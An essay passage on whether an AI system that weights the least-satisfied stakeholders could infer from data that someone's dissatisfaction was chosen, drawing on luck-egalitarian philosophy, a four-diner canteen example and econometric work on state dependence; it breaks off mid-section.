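# Whether an AI system can infer from data that a stakeholder's dissatisfaction was chosen

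## Why the origin of a complaint matters to an AI system that favours the worst-off

An AI system often has to settle on one outcome for several people who want different things. A meal planner may pick one dinner for a whole household, and a language model may draft one statement for a group that disagrees about speed limits. Its builders need a rule that combines everyone's satisfaction into a single quantity to maximise. Some rules give extra weight to the people who are least satisfied. This protects people who would lose out if the system maximised average satisfaction, but it also gives more influence to people who are hard to please. Some egalitarian philosophers think people should get less of this extra influence if they chose to become hard to please. A system that followed this view would have to judge from its data where a person's dissatisfaction came from.

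The system's stakeholders are the people whose satisfaction counts in its objective. Each has a satisfaction score, a reported or estimated measure of how well an outcome suits them. An egalitarian objective is any rule for combining these scores that gives more weight to lower ones.

### From the sum to the minimum

The simplest rule adds up everyone's scores, but the total can hide how badly one person does. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show this with a two-person case in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. One decision gives the two people scores of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. The first decision wins if we compare sums, 3 to 2, but the second wins if we compare the scores of whoever does worst, 1 to 0.

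In economics, *maximin* means choosing the outcome with the highest minimum, and AI researchers have adopted the practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with one learned reward representing everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposed learning a separate reward for each group of people and training the model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

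Maximin is severe, since nobody counts except the person at the bottom. A change that lifted ninety-nine people from 0.3 to 0.9 would not raise the objective at all if the hundredth person stayed at 0.2. Many designers want something milder, and the usual choice is the power mean. For n people with positive scores u₁ to uₙ it is

M = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p)

where p is a number that the designer sets. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group exactly as the sum does. As p falls without limit, M approaches the minimum. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, and designers put the geometric mean in its place, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores together (the "Nash" rule).

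How much more does a low scorer count? Suppose person i's score rises by a tiny amount. Differentiating M with respect to uᵢ shows how fast the objective rises in response:

∂M/∂uᵢ = (1/n) · M^(1−p) · uᵢ^(p−1)

The part in front of uᵢ is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two people. The ratio of their marginal weights is

(uᵢ/uⱼ)^(p−1)

If p = −1 and one person is at 0.2 and another at 0.8, the ratio is (1/4)^(−2), or 16, so a small gain for the person at 0.2 is worth sixteen times the same gain for the person at 0.8. The ratio would be 1 at p = 1, 4 at p = 0, and 4,096 at p = −5. These figures hold only for small changes. With p = −1, the ratio falls from 16 to 4 once the unhappier person reaches 0.4.

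In alignment research, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula in *Who Should We Listen to More?* to decide whose preferences to ask about when human feedback is scarce. Their scores measure how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences, not how satisfied the person is. They also add a fixed amount to every score before applying the exponent, which reduces extreme differences in weight. With an exponent of −5 and an added 0.5, one of the settings they tested, someone at 0.2 would count about 41 times as much as someone at 0.8, rather than 4,096 times.

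It is less clear how much the choice of p changes what a system does. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that a small change in p can produce a dramatically different policy. But Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested a model that wrote candidate consensus statements for small groups, predicted how far each member would agree with each statement, and combined the predictions under different rules. Neither the average nor the lowest agreement rating differed reliably from rule to rule. Both results are probably right for their own settings. The rules can pick different options only when the options trade one person's satisfaction against another's, as they do on a shared menu. Statements written to win general agreement may involve few such trade-offs.

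The scores also have to mean the same thing for everyone. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates what each rule requires. The minimum requires only a ranking of who is better off than whom. The sum requires gains that are comparable between people. A power mean with any other exponent requires a common scale with a real zero, on which 0.4 is twice as good as 0.2 whoever reports it. That is a demanding requirement for ratings typed into an app. Bakker and colleagues state that they assume comparable scores, and the sixteen-to-one figure depends on a similar assumption.

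### The responsibility filter

None of these formulas accounts for why a score is low. Luck egalitarianism gives a reason to include this. Its central claim, according to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025), is that it is unjust when some people do worse than others without having chosen this or brought it on themselves. On the usual version, people should be compensated only for disadvantages they did not choose, and should bear the consequences of their free choices.

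Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, illustrates the idea with two people who each need twice the normal resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. The other needs kidney dialysis. A rule based only on welfare would give both the double share. Cohen thought that making other people pay for the shopper's avoidable waste was a kind of exploitation, but he saw no such egalitarian objection to paying for the dialysis.

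Carried over to an AI objective, the idea suggests a responsibility filter: a step that reduces the weight of dissatisfaction when the system judges that the person chose it. The mathematics has an obvious slot for this. Give each person a separate weight wᵢ inside the power mean, and the ratio of two people's marginal weights becomes

(wᵢ/wⱼ) · (uᵢ/uⱼ)^(p−1)

Ding and colleagues' formula already includes such a weight, w. They use it to favour people who matter especially to an application, such as students who like Socratic questioning in a program built for guided practice. They don't propose giving anyone less weight for their choices, which a filter would do by setting w below its normal value.

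How far below depends on p. To give a person at 0.2 no more marginal influence than an unfiltered person at 0.8, the filter has to cut the first person's weight to 1/16 when p = −1 and to 1/4,096 when p = −5. As p approaches minus infinity, the filter stops working, because the minimum of a set of scores is the same whatever weights are attached, as Pardeshi and colleagues point out. A designer who wanted both strict maximin and a responsibility filter would need a cruder tool, such as leaving the person out of the minimum or replacing their score with an estimate of what it would have been without the choice. The more strongly an objective favours the worst-off, the more drastic the filter has to be, and the more its errors matter.

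As of 2022, this was an idea from philosophy that engineers had hardly used. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of how researchers had built ethical principles into AI, found no earlier example that used luck egalitarianism. The survey also notes that it is often hard to tell what is genuinely within a person's control.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats learning what people prefer as a statistical task and choosing how to combine their preferences as a normative one, and keeps the two apart. This is convenient because statisticians can estimate the scores without taking a view on justice, and the people who pick p don't need any data about individuals. A responsibility filter also removes this separation, because once the designers decide that the origin of a complaint counts, somebody has to estimate it for each person.

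### Four people in a canteen

In a simple example, an AI system plans the lunch menu of a workplace canteen for four regular diners named Ines, Joel, Lena and Karim. After a few weeks it asks each of them to rate how well the menu suits them from 0 to 1, and all four answer 0.2.

Software of this general kind exists. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) describes menu design in which a language model estimates how much a population of diners would like each recipe, and an optimiser then picks the set with the highest expected satisfaction within limits on climate impact and animal welfare. A closer example is the household planner in *FairFRESH*, which Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) tested on simulated four-person households. It estimates how much each member would like each food, then shares out the pantry by the sum, the minimum or the Nash rule. For shared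 dishes, they calculated that rotating the meals over a week would leave the worst-off member 38% better off than repeating the best single meal.

The four diners arrived at the same number by different routes.

| Diner | Reports | Actually feels | What lies behind the report | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.2 | 0.2 | A lifelong digestive disorder makes most dishes unpleasant for her | Unchosen disadvantage |
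| Joel | 0.2 | 0.2 | He trained his palate for pleasure, and ordinary food now disappoints him | Cultivated dissatisfaction |
| Lena | 0.2 | 0.2 | She trained her palate as Joel did, but in order to gain influence over the menu | Strategic dissatisfaction |
| Karim | 0.2 | 0.6 | He is content with the menu and lies about it | Feigned dissatisfaction |

Lena is unusual because she knew that the system favours the least satisfied and made herself one of them for that reason. She isn't lying, and lunch is as dreary for her as it is for Joel.

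Because the four reports are identical, a planner that uses the power mean gives all four diners the same marginal weight, whatever p is. A luck egalitarian would keep Ines's weight full and probably reduce Joel's and Lena's, though whether by the same amount is open to argument. Karim's case needs no theory of responsibility, because his report is simply false. If he honestly reported 0.6, then at p = −1 he would count (0.6/0.2)^(−2), or one ninth, as much as each of the others. Lying therefore makes his relative weight nine times what it should be, and under maximin he can hold the recorded minimum at 0.2 until he gets a menu he likes.

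### What a person feels and how they came to feel it

The system therefore has to find out both what a person feels now and their preference history, meaning the events, influences and decisions that led to their preference. In the weighted formula, present feeling belongs in the score u and preference history belongs in the weight w.

Knowing how much someone enjoys a meal does not tell the canteen how they came to have that taste, or the other way round. A perfect instrument for measuring enjoyment would expose Karim's false report. It would also confirm the 0.2 that the system already had for Ines, Joel and Lena, but it would not show how each of them came to that level. A complete record of Joel's wine courses and tasting holidays would show how he trained his palate, but not whether his enjoyment of today's soup is 0.2 or 0.5.

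Most existing systems are designed to find out only about the present. One example is the dinner planner that Sathvik and colleagues built. If someone had entered Ines's disorder in her health profile, the planner would turn it into rules about foods it must not serve her. It would treat Joel's and Lena's palates simply as taste, which it infers from what each person ate the day before. Two people who ate the same foods get the same taste representation, however they came to like those foods. This is sensible for a dinner planner, whose job is to predict what people will enjoy.

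Asking about people's history is also more intrusive than asking about their present state. Cohen jokes about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who comes to the door and asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" An official applying a responsibility filter would also have to ask how the householder got that way.

The canteen's system must estimate how probable each of the four histories is for a given diner. It has a report of 0.2 and some other data, perhaps past orders, food left on plates, ratings of single dishes and a health form that not everyone filled in. All four diners sent the same number, so the system can only tell them apart using the other data or assumptions about how people with different histories tend to behave. The health form may help with Ines, unless no doctor ever diagnosed her. Real diners will often have more than one of these histories. For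 example, someone with a mild disorder may also have taken up fine food.

Cohen put "a vast range of cases" between people whose trouble is plainly their own fault and people who are plainly unlucky. In these cases it is unclear whether fault applies at all. His example was grumpy people, who also need more than others do to become a bit cheerful. It is very hard to say whether they deserve pity or blame. Better records would settle some of these cases. Others would stay open even to an observer who knew the person's whole life, because philosophers have argued about expensive tastes for decades and still disagree over what it takes for someone like Joel to have chosen his dissatisfaction.

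## What it means for dissatisfaction to be chosen

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) examined what egalitarians should try to make equal. His best-known test case is Louis, who, as Cohen retells it, deliberately acquired tastes for ancient claret and plovers' eggs and now needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare. If justice required equal welfare, other people would have to give up part of their own share to satisfy these tastes.

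Almost nobody in the debate thinks Louis should be compensated for his tastes, but they disagree about why, and a responsibility filter would need to detect something different depending on the reason. Dworkin concluded that egalitarians should equalise resources rather than welfare, and he counted a person's physical and mental powers as resources. On this view, people are not compensated for their tastes, with an exception for cravings, and it makes no difference how Louis acquired his.

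Two replies appeared in 1989. Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* keeps welfare as the measure but proposes equalising people's chances of achieving it. People have equal opportunity when their options offer the same prospects of satisfaction and they are equally able to use those options. Someone who then cultivates an expensive preference has no valid complaint about ending up with less welfare. Cohen's version, equal access to advantage, also counts things that matter to people apart from their effect on happiness, such as the ability to walk. Cohen also rejects Louis's claim, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste.

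Cohen and Dworkin disagree about people who did not choose their tastes. Cohen imagines Fred, who loves fishing, and Paul, who loves photography. Fishing is cheap and photography is expensive, so Paul has a less pleasant life. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography because Paul could not have helped disliking fishing. Dworkin would not, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can.

Thomas Scanlon, another philosopher in the debate, doubted that a taste's history matters. He thought an intense interest gives someone the same claim on other people's help whether it grew out of a conscious decision or a string of chance encounters. If he is right, a responsibility filter serves no purpose. Cohen replied with an example of two people who have the same expensive interest and can't get rid of it. One took it up knowing what it would cost, and the other acquired it by chance. Cohen thinks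 the second person has a stronger claim to help as a matter of justice, though people might help the first out of charity. Anyone who shares that intuition has to say which fact about the first person makes the difference.

### Choosing a taste and choosing its cost

The simplest meaning of "chosen" concerns the taste itself. A person chose a taste if they once lacked it, could have gone on without it, and did something in order to acquire it. Louis and Joel both meet this condition, but it is too crude to serve as a filter because it ignores what the person could have known about the consequences.

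*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) gives an example in which Steve and Harry have £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, while Steve gets 1 from a hamburger and 10 from a steak. With his £10, Harry can get 50 units of welfare, but Steve can get only 10. Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately replaced it, so by the simple test he chose his disadvantage.

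Now suppose that steaks also cost £2 when Steve changed his taste, and that nobody could have predicted the price rise. With £10 he could have bought five steaks, which would have given him 50 units of welfare, the same as Harry. His choice put him at no disadvantage when he made it, so the whole gap of 40 units comes from the price rise.

Cohen later corrected his theory to deal with cases like this. In 1989 he had asked whether people were responsible for their tastes, but in "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004) he said the question should be whether they are responsible for their tastes being expensive. Dworkin calls the misfortune of having a preference "bad preference luck" and the misfortune of its costing so much "bad price luck". Steve has had only bad price luck. He would lose his claim if he had expected the price rise and gambled against it, or had wanted steak to be expensive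 because he likes expensive things.

This gives a second, stricter condition. A person chose a taste with foresight if they chose it and expected, or could reasonably have been expected to realise, that it would be hard to satisfy. The evidence has to cover what the person knew and what the options looked like when they chose it. For an AI system that picks from a menu, the equivalent of the price is whatever makes a taste hard to serve. For example, a diner who came to love fish while the kitchen served it daily did not choose to be disappointed when the supplier closed.

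What "could reasonably have been expected" also depends on the person. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson imagines a prudent choice that requires a calculation one person finds easy, another finds painful and a third can't do. He would adjust for such differences before holding anyone responsible for their choice. Cohen thinks responsibility comes in degrees, so the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less cause they have for complaint now. His view suits a filter that can set any weight from zero to full. It also means that a record showing only that someone took a wine course is weak evidence that they chose their dissatisfaction.

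A choice can also lower someone's satisfaction without changing their tastes. Arneson mentions a person who puts saving the whales ahead of their own welfare, and Dworkin describes two scholars, one of whom will give up more social pleasure than the other for creative work. A filter that detected only cultivated tastes would miss both cases.

Not every cultivated taste calls for a penalty. Cohen discusses Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and began wanting to watch bullfights. Jude now needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, but still less than other people need. A strict rule about choice would deny him the extra money, but Cohen sees no injustice in paying for his trip to Spain. A filter that compared Jude only with his earlier self would give his dissatisfaction less weight, even though he still asks for less than other people do.

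### Keeping a taste

Some people never chose a taste but could get rid of it now. According to Arneson, no one's preferences develop entirely through factors within their control. They may still be able to change a preference, at some sacrifice. So a taste can be "chosen" in a third sense, failing to unlearn, when the person knows of a way to lose it, could reasonably make the sacrifice required, and doesn't.

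This can apply to someone who had no part in the taste's origin, such as a person who prefers plovers' eggs because their family ate them. Under Cohen's 1989 rule, people who could not have avoided a disadvantage but could overcome it can ask for help overcoming it. They can't expect compensation for the disadvantage unless that would take fewer resources than overcoming it. A menu planner might therefore offer someone a gradual introduction to unfamiliar food before giving their low ratings extra weight indefinitely.

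People often keep a taste because they approve of it, and Dworkin based his exception for cravings on this. Under the identification test, he treats a taste as a handicap, and so as grounds for compensation, only if its owner wishes they did not have it. A person endorses a taste if they would keep it given the choice. The test has a practical advantage for an AI system because it concerns the person's present attitude, which the system can ask about.

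Cohen thinks that whether people wish they lacked a taste is the wrong test of who should get help. Some people with cravings have never reflected on them enough to wish them away, and he thinks it unfair to refuse them help for that reason. Someone who loves hard-to-get music may be glad to love it and regret only the expense. Arneson makes a similar point with two tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without renouncing its religion. A survey would therefore have to ask "Do you wish you didn't want this?" and "Do you wish this were easier to get?" separately, because many people will answer no to the first and yes to the second.

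A few people did not choose their dissatisfaction but would not choose to be rid of it either. Scanlon described believers whose religion makes them feel guilty. They did not choose the guilt, but they think they ought to feel it and would not remove it if they could. Cohen accepted that compensating them seems odd, and he amended his principle to cover disadvantages that people did not choose and would choose not to suffer. A stakeholder with a low satisfaction score may therefore not want to raise it.

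Cohen's 2004 essay separates brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a belief that the thing is worth valuing. In a larger change to his view, he no longer thought people should bear the cost of an expensive judgmental taste merely because they chose it. He argued that it is unreasonable to expect people to turn away from what they believe to be good.

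If Joel sincerely believes that fine cooking is one of the great human achievements, Dworkin treats that belief as a reason to refuse him extra help, while Cohen treats it as a reason to offer it. A designer therefore could not determine from more data about Joel's beliefs whether to raise or lower his weight.

The timing of the belief matters too. On Knight's reading, a judgement that the object is valuable excuses the choice only if the person made it before acquiring the taste and developed the taste because of it. Someone who drifted into liking claret and later worked out why it is admirable does not qualify. It would be hard to tell from an interview today whether the judgement came first.

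Knight also doubts that chosen brute tastes exist. Anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste must see some value in doing so, or the effort makes no sense. Even a person who tries Diet Coke out of curiosity thinks it worth finding out what it tastes like. If every value judgement excuses a choice, nearly every chosen taste qualifies for compensation and Cohen's theory comes close to plain equality of welfare. If only some do, Cohen needs to explain which. He hints that people who develop tastes out of snobbery should get nothing, but snobs act on value judgements too. Knight suggests, more modestly, that a strong value judgement might reduce a person's responsibility for the choice. This version seems the most usable for a filter because it makes the judgement one consideration among several.

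### Whether the idea of a chosen taste collapses

Dworkin attacked the choice-based theories more directly in his later work, arguing that equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equality of welfare. Louis cultivated his palate because he already wanted to be a person of refinement, and he did not cultivate that wish. Dworkin thought that every chosen taste can be traced back to an unchosen one. If unchosen tastes warrant compensation, then all tastes do, including Louis's taste for claret.

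Arneson had already accepted in 1989 that equality of welfare and equal opportunity for welfare amount to the same thing if hard determinism is true and nobody has free choice. Other luck egalitarians have since denied that Dworkin proved that one ideal collapses into the other, or that their idea of luck is defective.

Dworkin's argument works well against the view that people are responsible only for choices with no unchosen causes, but Cohen never held that view. He said that no aspect of a person's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. Suppose two people have the same unchosen wish for refinement. One trains their palate after a friend explains how expensive it will be, and the other does so with no idea. They differ in what they knew and could have avoided, and a theory that treats responsibility as a matter of degree can take that difference into account. Dworkin's argument does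 weaken a filter that sorts people into those who chose their dissatisfaction and those who didn't, and gives the first group no weight.

### Why anyone would choose to be hard to please

Louis's project seems odd. Kaplow (2006) points out in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that it looks irrational to choose a taste that makes satisfaction harder to get, and that people's reasons for doing so might affect how we should treat them.

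Economists have a model of how such a choice could make sense. In the account that Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, put forward, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their own experiences. When they consider a new worldview, they look at the life it would lead to through both pairs of eyes, the ones they have now and the ones they would have later. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the balance. In the simplest case a person compares possible worldviews by the value of

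(1 − λ) · U(new worldview, new action) + λ · U(current worldview, new action)

where U is the satisfaction that an action gives under a worldview, and the new action is whatever the person would do after changing. A flexible person has a low λ and mostly trusts the judgement of their future self. A person with λ close to 1 judges the new life almost entirely by present standards.

Suppose that someone with plain tastes gets 0.6 from ordinary meals and, allowing for the expense, 0.5 from elaborate ones. Training their palate would change these figures to 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping their plain tastes and eating ordinary meals is worth 0.6, while training their palate and eating elaborate meals is worth (1 − λ) · 0.9 + λ · 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.4λ. The second value is higher whenever λ is below 0.75, so only a sufficiently flexible person will train. Once trained, the person values a return to plain tastes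 and ordinary meals at 0.6 − 0.4λ, which is always less than the 0.9 they now get from elaborate meals.

This explains how Louis could choose his taste knowingly and without wanting to exploit others. It also illustrates Dworkin's regress. Two people with λ values of 0.7 and 0.8 would make opposite choices from the same options, and the model treats each person's λ as given.

If elaborate meals are unavailable, the trained person gets 0.2 from ordinary food but could get 0.6 by readopting plain tastes. Both terms of the formula now refer to the same meal, so relearning is worth 0.6 − 0.4λ, which exceeds 0.2 for every λ below 1. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that when people have two worldviews and only one possible action, they immediately drop the worldview that gives them less from that action. A person who stays miserable on a fixed menu therefore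 doesn't fit the simple picture of someone free to change. They may be unable to retrain their palate, since real palates are harder to change than the model's worldviews, or they may eat well elsewhere, or they may expect their misery to change the menu.

The appendix also gives a more sympathetic reason for keeping an unhappy outlook. A happier outlook may lead to a third one, and to a way of life that the person now detests. If they detest it enough, they will keep at least part of the old outlook for a long time. For example, a vegetarian might refuse to become relaxed about a mixed menu for fear of ending up a contented meat-eater. Such a person has chosen not to unlearn a taste, but isn't trying to take any of anyone else's share.

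Lena does have such designs. Her dissatisfaction is strategic if she acquired the taste and would not have done so without the extra influence that low satisfaction brings. The formula covers both her and Joel, who differ only in that he buys his better meals in restaurants and she expects the planner to provide hers. The strategic meaning is hard to verify because it depends on what would have happened under a different rule. Mixed motives make it harder still. Someone who wanted both the pleasure and the influence might have trained their palate for either reason alone, in which case the condition is false even though the influence was part of the plan.

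Feigned dissatisfaction, like Karim's, has a simpler condition: the reported score is lower than the felt one.

### People who have learned to be content

Choice and circumstance can also push satisfaction up. Jon Elster, a social theorist, named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. The economist Amartya Sen raised the same problem for measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are, since people with little hope of anything better may learn to want little. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. The one-action case above produces them almost mechanically, because once someone's alternatives are taken away, the outlook that makes the best of what remains wins.

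An egalitarian objective gives too little weight to people who have adapted to poor options. Suppose two people have the same poor options, and one reports 0.2 while the other has adapted and reports 0.7. In a power mean with p = −1, the adapted person has only about one twelfth of the other's marginal weight. A responsibility filter would not correct this, because it does not check the causes of high scores.

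Cohen's theory can at least account for the problem, because he counts more than welfare as advantage. He mentions Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy by any standard but whom egalitarians would still give a wheelchair. Tim is happy because of his sunny temperament, not because he has lowered his hopes, but a system built to maximize satisfaction scores would overlook him as it would someone who had. To notice either case, a system needs information about people's circumstances from a source other than their ratings.

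Arneson's theory offers a partial remedy because it counts the preferences people would have after calm deliberation with full information. It could therefore discount a preference that someone holds only because they don't know what else is possible. But he adds a refinement for preferences too fixed to change. If someone is bound to go on preferring cheap wine to Shelley, a friend who wants to benefit them should give them the wine. For a thoroughly adapted person, this refinement may discount their contentment very little. Arneson concedes in a note that his approach seems to need an account of healthy preference formation that does not rest on preferences.

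Elster distinguished unnoticed adaptation from deliberate self-training, and self-training is awkward for luck egalitarians too. John Rawls, whose theory of justice started much of this debate, thought it unfair to spare some people the results of their poor foresight by giving less to those who had adjusted their tastes to their means. An unfiltered egalitarian objective does this. If a diner works at liking the canteen's food, her score rises and she loses influence over the menu. A filter that restored fairness between her and Joel would have to take her effort into account as well as his.

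### The evidence that each meaning requires

Only two of the seven meanings, endorsement and feigning, depend directly on the person's present attitudes and feelings. Failing to unlearn depends on what the person could do now, and the other four depend on the past, including what the person believed then or would have done under another rule. One person may fit several of these meanings at once, as Louis does.

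| Meaning of "chosen" | True when | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the taste | The person once lacked it, could have gone on without it, and acted to acquire it | Dated traces of the effort, and different habits beforehand | The taste goes back to childhood, illness or accident |
| Chose it with foresight | They also expected it to be hard to satisfy, or should have | A warning they understood, or high prices at the time | An unforeseeable later change in price or supply |
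| Fails to unlearn it | They know of a bearable way to lose it and don't take it | Refusal of free help that works for similar people | Serious attempts that failed |
| Endorses it now | They would keep the taste if they could drop it | A considered answer that separates the taste from its cost | A settled wish to be rid of it |
| Holds it as a judgement of value | They valued its object first and developed the taste for that reason | Reasons they gave before acquiring it | The taste came first and the reasons later |
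| Adopted it to gain influence | They would not have acquired it if low scores carried no extra weight | A stated plan, or training that began once they learned the rule | The taste predates the rule or their knowledge of it |
| Feigns it | They report less satisfaction than they feel | A reliable measure of present enjoyment well above the report | A reliable measure that matches the report |

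## Why present behaviour and memory do not reveal a preference's history

Four of the seven meanings of "chosen" depend on a person's past. A menu planner mostly observes the present: what people order, what they leave on the plate and how they rate it. More of this data would help the canteen's system predict which lunches Ines and Joel will enjoy next month, but would not settle whether either chose to be so hard to please.

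### Two histories that end in the same preferences

Suppose that Ines and Joel now have exactly the same preferences over everything the kitchen can cook. Call these preferences θ, and call the two possible histories h₁ (a lifelong disorder) and h₂ (a trained palate). Let D be all the choices that the system will observe from today on. If people's choices depend on their past only through their present preferences, then

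P(D | h₁) = P(D | θ) = P(D | h₂)

Bayes' rule gives the effect that D should have on the odds between the two histories:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The first fraction on the right is 1 whatever D contains, so the odds do not change. If the disorder was three times as likely as the trained palate before any lunches were observed, it is still three times as likely after ten thousand. Statisticians call two such histories observationally equivalent. The true history is not identifiable from present choices, because even unlimited data of that kind would not determine it.

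In practice, Ines and Joel may well react differently to new dishes. If the kitchen served an elaborate tasting menu for a day, Joel might love it while Ines felt as ill as ever. The system would then have good reason to doubt that Joel has a disorder like hers. But a diner who grew up in his parents' restaurant would react just as Joel did, and he never chose his palate. Serving new dishes can rule out histories that lead to different tastes, but it can't distinguish between histories that lead to the same tastes. The comparison of Joel and Lena shows this problem most clearly, since they trained their palates in the same way and differ only in why they did it.

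A person's history sometimes affects their behaviour in ways that do not depend on their preferences. For example, Joel may describe the soup in words he learned on a wine course. His wording is useful evidence of his history, though the restaurant owners' son probably knows the same words.

Karim is easier to catch because his report conflicts with his present preferences. Suppose anyone can swap the hot lunch for a sandwich, which is worth 0.4 to each of the four diners. Ines, Joel and Lena get 0.2 from the hot lunch, so they take the sandwich. Karim gets 0.6 from the hot lunch and would rather keep it, which contradicts his report of 0.2. He can hide the lie by taking the sandwich, but he then loses 0.2 of real satisfaction every time. The test works only if the system knows roughly what the sandwich is worth to him, and one refusal proves little, since he may have wanted something hot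 that day. Repeated trade-offs of this kind can still expose feigned dissatisfaction, but they cannot expose Lena's, because she dislikes the lunch as much as she says.

### What past choices add

Now suppose that the canteen has kept everyone's orders for years, and that people who ordered elaborate meals in the past are more likely to order them today. Those meals may have trained their palates, or the diners may have liked elaborate food all along.

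Economists know this problem from research on employment and unemployment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two reasons why people who have experienced something are more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed their preferences or options, which he called true state dependence. Or they may have differed from other people from the start in some unmeasured way, and the past experience is only a sign of that difference, which he called spurious state dependence.

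Heckman explained the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures and put each ball back after drawing it. A person who has often drawn red will probably do so again, but only because their urn always held a larger share of red balls. In the other, everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds more red balls to it, which makes that person more likely to draw red again.

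Two periods of data may not be enough to tell these accounts apart. Suppose diners choose between an elaborate and a plain lunch in each of two years. On the first account, half of them have a fixed 0.8 chance of choosing the elaborate lunch each year, and the other half have a fixed 0.2 chance. On the second, everyone starts with a 0.5 chance. Eating the elaborate lunch raises the chance to 0.68 for the following year, and eating the plain one lowers it to 0.32.

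| Choices in years 1 and 2 | Stable differences between people | Effect of past consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate, elaborate | ½(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34 | 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 |
| Elaborate, plain | ½(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 |
| Plain, elaborate | ½(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 |
| Plain, plain | ½(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34 | 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 |

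The proportions match in every row, so data from a million diners would distinguish the two accounts no better than data from a hundred. On both accounts, people who chose the elaborate lunch in the first year are about twice as likely as the others to choose it in the second year, but the first lunch influences the later choice only on the second account.

A third year of data helps if we restrict how past choices can affect taste. If people's tastes differ but stay stable, someone who has chosen the elaborate lunch twice will choose it again with a probability of about 0.76. If only the most recent lunch affects taste, the probability is 0.68, so the data can separate the two accounts. But if a second elaborate lunch adds to the effect of the first, the probability may also rise to 0.76, and with suitable probabilities for the other sequences, the two accounts again make the same predictions.

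Even an arbitrarily long record may not show whether earlier choices changed later ones or people differed from the start. Suppose each person draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. Every sequence of draws, however long, has the same probability as it would if each person had a fixed chance of drawing red, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. The effect of past draws is easier to detect in Heckman's example because he adds balls only after a red draw. The chance of red can then only rise, and a long enough record would show this.

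Heckman's remedy, in the simplest case, is to follow the same people over time and give each person a separate baseline. An analyst who uses a single baseline for everyone will mistake lasting differences between people for effects of experience. In Heckman's study of married women's employment, past work strongly affected current work among women beyond childbearing age, even after he allowed for differences between them. Methods that accounted poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect.

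He also found that the unmeasured differences drifted over time, so even a fixed baseline for each person was too simple. The same is probably true of food. A diner's liking for rich meals may fade with age or change after an illness, and an analyst who assumes a fixed baseline could blame the change on what the diner ate.

### Changes that come from outside

A change in what diners eat helps a great deal if something other than their own wishes causes it. For example, a supplier's bankruptcy might remove the elaborate menu from half of a company's canteens for six months. If eating elaborate food sustains a taste for it, diners at those canteens should want it less when it returns than diners elsewhere do. If the taste is a stable trait, they should immediately return to their old orders.

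This comparison assumes that the two sets of diners were similar beforehand, that the closure affected their tastes only through what they ate, and that those affected by it didn't eat the same food elsewhere. It also gives only an average effect, so it doesn't show whether Joel in particular would have liked today's lunch if he had never trained his palate.

In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues used a similar idea to study why people keep the same health insurance. They looked at how customers switched when plan features changed, while allowing each person a lasting preference for each plan. They inferred much smaller switching costs than the usual methods do, so much of what looked like attachment developed while in a plan was probably a preference people already had. For groceries, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi warned in *State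 Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* that researchers had often documented brand loyalty without establishing that its cause could be identified when customers differ in unknown ways.

Even with a perfect answer to Heckman's question, the canteen would not know whether a diner chose his taste. If years of elaborate meals created that taste, he may have sought them out, or his employer may have sent him to dinner with clients every week. Both cases are true state dependence, but a luck egalitarian would treat them differently.

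### A new taste or a new skill

There is also more than one way to describe what training changes. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for other causes when behaviour changes. Its main example is someone who listens to good music and comes to want more of it. The usual explanation is that listening changes the person's taste.

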